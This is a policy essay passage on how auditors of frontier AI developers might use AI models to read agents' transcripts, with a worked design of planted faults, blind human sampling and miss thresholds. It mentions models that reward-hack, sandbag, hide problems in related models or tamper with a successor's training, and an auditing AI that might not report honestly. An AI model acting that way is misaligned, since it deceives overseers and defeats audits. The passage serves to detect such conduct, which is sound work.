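The narrowest exclusion bars only the audited developer's models. Critics of METR's Hugging Face investigation raised a similar idea when they asked whether the team could also have used another company's model. The rule protects against a model that conceals problems in related models or favours them. It gives much less protection against ordinary mistakes that models from different developers share.

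Using a rival's tool again raises worries about confidentiality and the rival's interest in a bad result. Bak-Coleman describes a similar conflict in medical guidelines, where the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a panelist with ties to the maker of a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Auditors could likewise let a rival's model pick out transcripts but not grade them. A rival would gain from too many accusations rather than too few, and people can dismiss false ones by reading the transcripts.

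Auditors also need the developer's permission to bring in the tool. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week assessment starting in December 2026. Transluce's staff may use some of their own tools, but they will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. A rule on independent tools would therefore also have to require the developer to let auditors use a model of their choice on site.

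### A model that the auditor runs

An auditor could also use an open-weight model, whose maker has released the weights for anyone to run. The maker can't withdraw it halfway through the audit, change it without notice or add a filter that blocks the work, as happened when Hall and Thompson tried to use two Anthropic models. If the model runs inside the secure site, the transcripts stay there. A second team could repeat the analysis years later with the same version.

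The auditor would have to pay for hardware and for an engineer to maintain it. A badly configured model can also perform below its real ability without this being obvious from average results, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments including the US, the UK and the EU. This risk is greatest when evaluators host the model themselves. The guidance recommends comparing early results with published scores.

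An open-weight model may also read transcripts less accurately than the best commercial model. The measurements of such models' errors come from tests in which they judged simple claims, so auditors would need to test the model on transcripts before relying on it.

### Who pays for the computing

If METR's twelve sweeps covered about 31 billion tokens, its $400,000 of credits comes to roughly $13 per million tokens. A transcript that takes a person half an hour to read has about 10,000 tokens. At that price, having an AI read 10,000 such transcripts once would cost about $1,300, which any audit team could pay itself. If the transcripts were as long as those in the Hugging Face case, it would cost about $260,000, and a small nonprofit would need help paying.

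In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, Garcia and Siegel Singh propose that developers who opt in pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would finance accredited private auditors and assign them to audits. Those developers could no longer choose their own auditors. Garcia and Siegel Singh rely on private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A post on the forum LessWrong, *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, favors nonprofit auditors funded by companies, governments and donors, without depending on any one of them.

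In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, and that it refuses payment that depends on the outcome. Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI but lets the company cover computing costs. A fee is better than credits for the choice of AI tools, because an auditor can spend money on any company's model. But a fee makes the auditor's income depend on the client, so a public or shared fund looks better than either.

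### Planted faults and blind reading

The rules so far concern who controls the tool. Auditors also need to know what the tool misses, and they could find out by having someone outside the reading team write or stage transcripts with known misconduct and mix them with the real ones. The technique already exists, since auditing games plant faults in models and METR's MALT collection contains staged transcripts. Producing the transcripts takes staff time, and they have to look like the developer's own, which may require access to the developer's agents.

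A tool that passes has recognised only the kinds of misconduct that the auditors thought of. METR's staged sandbagging, for example, was often obvious. Auditors could also fool themselves by adjusting the tool's instructions until it catches every planted fault and then reporting that result as its detection rate. For a similar problem, the International Network tells evaluators never to use the same test items to adjust a test and to report its final result. Here, that rule would require a new set of planted faults after every change to the instructions.

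People should also read a random sample of real transcripts. The guidance says evaluators should compare the output of AI graders and transcript scanners with human judgements "on a representative sample". It also suggests using several graders, measuring how often they agree, and applying prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a small set of human labels to correct an AI's results on a larger dataset.

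The guidance doesn't require people to read the sample before seeing the AI's verdict. The experiments with radiologists and pathologists suggest that they should, because a wrong AI verdict can change an expert's mind. Reading first adds no work if the team was going to read the sample anyway, but it rules out letting the AI choose which passages people see.

### Work to keep for ordinary software and for people

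Some checks need no judgement. A short program can determine whether an agent ran a particular command, or whether every run in the computing records has a transcript, and give the same answer every time. OpenAI's text search for the message board shows how much a simple rule can do. The International Network tells evaluators to weigh AI graders, whose answers can vary between runs, against rule-based ones.

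Such rules are narrow, though. A program that looks for deleted logs will miss an agent that overwrites them instead. The guidance also warns that automation can push evaluators to measure what machines can score easily rather than what the evaluators wanted to know. This risk applies to both rules and AI graders.

Bertini and Ahmed want people to answer for an audit's conclusion. This takes little time, as Bowman's two hours of work suggest. But the rule achieves little by itself, because a person can sign a report without looking at anything. It would achieve more if the signer had to check the sources and explain how the team had tested the AI's verdict that the rest of the record had no problems.

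### What auditors should disclose

Disclosure lets outsiders judge whether the auditors followed any of these rules. The International Network recommends keeping complete logs of the model under test and the AI grader, along with the model version, instructions and settings. *Audit Cards* (2025) surveys 25 earlier works and proposes a standard format for reporting an evaluation's background, its design choices and the reasons for them. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED similarly asks evaluators to explain why they developed a test and which contexts the results apply to.

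None of this takes much work if the team keeps records as it goes. The bigger drawback is that a developer could learn from published instructions what the auditor's tool looks for, and could train a model on those instructions, deliberately or by accident. Auditors could publish the tool's name, version and measured error rates, and give the full instructions only to a regulator or a second auditor.

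METR's report on the Hugging Face case is evidence that disclosure works, since critics took many of their objections from limitations METR had listed in it. But contracts can limit disclosure. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

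### Embedded evaluators

Audit teams can also increase their verification capacity with more time and better access. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the leaders of other AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a company with access like its employees'. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the leaders presented this as the first step in pacing frontier development.

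Apollo Research argues that tests on a finished model come too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, and some of the most serious risks come from models that a company uses internally long before release. For instance, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training. An evaluator who arrives a week before launch can't investigate that, no matter how good their tools are.

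The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for the same access to systems, data, tools and offices that senior employees have for comparable work, and for private conversations with staff. OpenAI's first arrangements provide less. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

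Even with full access, Apollo's six people couldn't read most of a large record in four months. Embedded auditors get more done because they can ask an engineer what a strange transcript means. But embedding doesn't replace AI assistance, and it may make independent assistance harder to get, since the tools senior employees use at an AI company presumably include the company's own models.

The main objection is that companies may capture embedded evaluators. Edwards and Chiodo worry about friendships in the office. Bak-Coleman worries more about incentives, and points out that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, can't stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation. Transluce and OpenAI, for instance, intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Nothing suggests that this has affected Transluce's judgement.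 Still, OpenAI decides how much access to grant and must approve each person Transluce sends.

Financial interests can complicate the relationship further. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025.

The open letter calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce can take disputes to an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. These measures help, but the developer still chooses whom to invite next, a choice that the Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse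 would remove.

AI assistance could also limit capture a little. If auditors fix the criteria in advance and have an AI system apply them to the whole record, an evaluator who is friendly to the developer can't quietly skip the worst transcripts, though she can still explain them away afterwards.

### What laws and standards say now

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, as summarized by Cooley, the requirement covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The audits begin in January 2028. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor's report must state whether the developer complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, assess its internal controls and recommend improvements.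 The developer may redact the report before publishing it.

Neither law firm mentions any rule on whether auditors may use AI or must disclose that they do. The closest requirement is that auditors follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", in Cooley's words. Frontier auditing has few settled standards, so whoever writes them could decide how auditors may use AI without any change to the law.

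Other states are still building the institutions that might write such standards. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures. One has a state agency convene working groups on auditor standards, and the other creates a register and bars unregistered auditors from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. In Congress, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. The published summaries of these measures cover who may audit, and they don't mention the auditor's AI tools either.

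A state could write specific rules about tools into law, but narrow rules can fail. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much. A law that named approved models would also be out of date within months.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. Roughly, a result must reflect what the test was meant to measure, hold outside the test, and come out the same when someone repeats it. An AI grader can undermine all three, but these requirements don't specify how to check the grader. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of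 General-Purpose AI models* covers the evaluators' qualifications and independence.

AEF-1 dates from December 2025, and Transluce and METR, among others, already use it. The provisions that Bak-Coleman and SecureBio describe cover ownership, employment, access and resources, but not the auditor's AI tools.

The International Network's guidance covers AI tools more fully than any of the other texts. It is voluntary and mainly addresses tests of what a model can do. Its formal scope excludes tests of agents and of how likely a model is to misbehave, although it says many of its practices also suit tests of agents. Frontier auditors probably need AI help most in those excluded areas.

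### What accountants already do

Financial auditors have more developed practices than AI safety auditors in three areas. The first is tool approval, which Ahmed wants each audit firm to control. In the OpenAI pilots, the audited company has much of that control because it provides the devices. In a financial audit, it would be unusual for the client to decide which software could check its books.

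Accountants also check AI output against the source. Auditors of frontier models can copy the sampling in the Australian guidance, but its first year of extra procedures is too long when both the tools and the audited models change every few months. They would have to repeat the checks for each new version of the tool, and probably for each new kind of record.

The third habit is documentation. ISA 230, the international standard on audit records, requires enough detail for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did and why. Using an AI reader makes that harder, because the same model may give a different answer when run again with the same instructions. Frontier auditors would therefore need to keep every AI verdict and the instructions that produced it.

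### One design for 10,000 transcripts

Suppose a developer gives an audit team 10,000 transcripts from its internal agents, and each takes half an hour to read. People would need 5,000 hours to read them all, which would cost $750,000 at METR's rate. The design below combines most of the rules and uses about 740 hours, or $111,000. The AI's false-positive rate is 5%, and the hours for programming and planting are guesses.

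| Step | Who does it | Transcripts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the record is complete; search for exact events, such as deleted logs | Ordinary software | 10,000 | 40 |
| Prepare planted faults | Staff who won't read the record | 100 with reward hacking, 100 with sandbagging | 200 |
| Read and grade before seeing any AI verdict | People | 300 real ones at random, plus 20 planted | 160 |
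| Read everything | A model from another developer, or an open-weight one | 10,000, plus all 200 planted | About $1,300 of computing |
| Read what the AI flagged and decide | People | About 680, plus any real cases | 340 |

Of the 680 flagged transcripts, about 500 are false alarms and 180 contain planted faults. The readers don't know which transcripts contain planted faults, so the last step tests the readers as well as the tool. The auditor pays for the computing. Only the staff who prepared the planted faults keep the list of them.

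If people find no serious misconduct in the random sample of 300 real transcripts, they can say with 95% confidence that it occurs in no more than about 1% of the record. Reading the sample also lets them check whether the AI was right to pass transcripts, because it will pass about 285 of the 300.

The team should decide before it starts which results would make it stop relying on the tool:

- The AI misses more than four of the 100 planted faults of one kind. The team then stops treating its silence as evidence that this kind of fault is absent, although it can still follow up the flags. A tool that really misses 10% of such faults would pass this test only about 2% of the time.
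- People find a serious fault in a transcript that the AI passed. One such case in 285 suggests about 33 in the 9,500 or so transcripts without a flag, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 185. The team has to work out why the AI missed it, revise the instructions, have the AI reread the record and test it on new planted faults.
- People miss more than four of their 20 planted faults. Readers who catch 90% would do this badly only about 4% of the time, so the team needs clearer criteria or better readers before it can use their verdicts to judge the AI.

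The limit of four misses is strict. A tool that catches 98% of planted faults would pass about 95% of the time, but one that catches 95% would fail more often than it passed. A team could allow more misses if it only wanted to know how common a behaviour was. The strict limit seems right when the team wants to claim that serious misconduct is absent, because it relies on the AI alone for about 95% of the record.

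Given the detection rates that Hall and Thompson found, the best models would probably pass the test for detecting reward hacking. A model that passed would have at least a 90% chance of flagging a single real case of the planted kind, compared with a 3% chance that the case would appear in the random sample. The 90% figure assumes that real cases are no harder to spot than planted ones and that the AI reports both honestly, so the team shouldn't rely on the design alone to rule out sabotage.

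The same models would fail on sandbagging. They catch around 80% of cases, so they would miss about 20 of the 100 planted ones. Adding a second AI reader would not be enough. If the two readers' errors overlap as much as those of commercial models on exam questions, both would still miss the same ten or so cases, and people would have nearly 300 more false alarms to read. The team would then have to state in the audit report that reading transcripts could not rule out sandbagging, and compare the audited model's performance across tasks or examine its internals instead.
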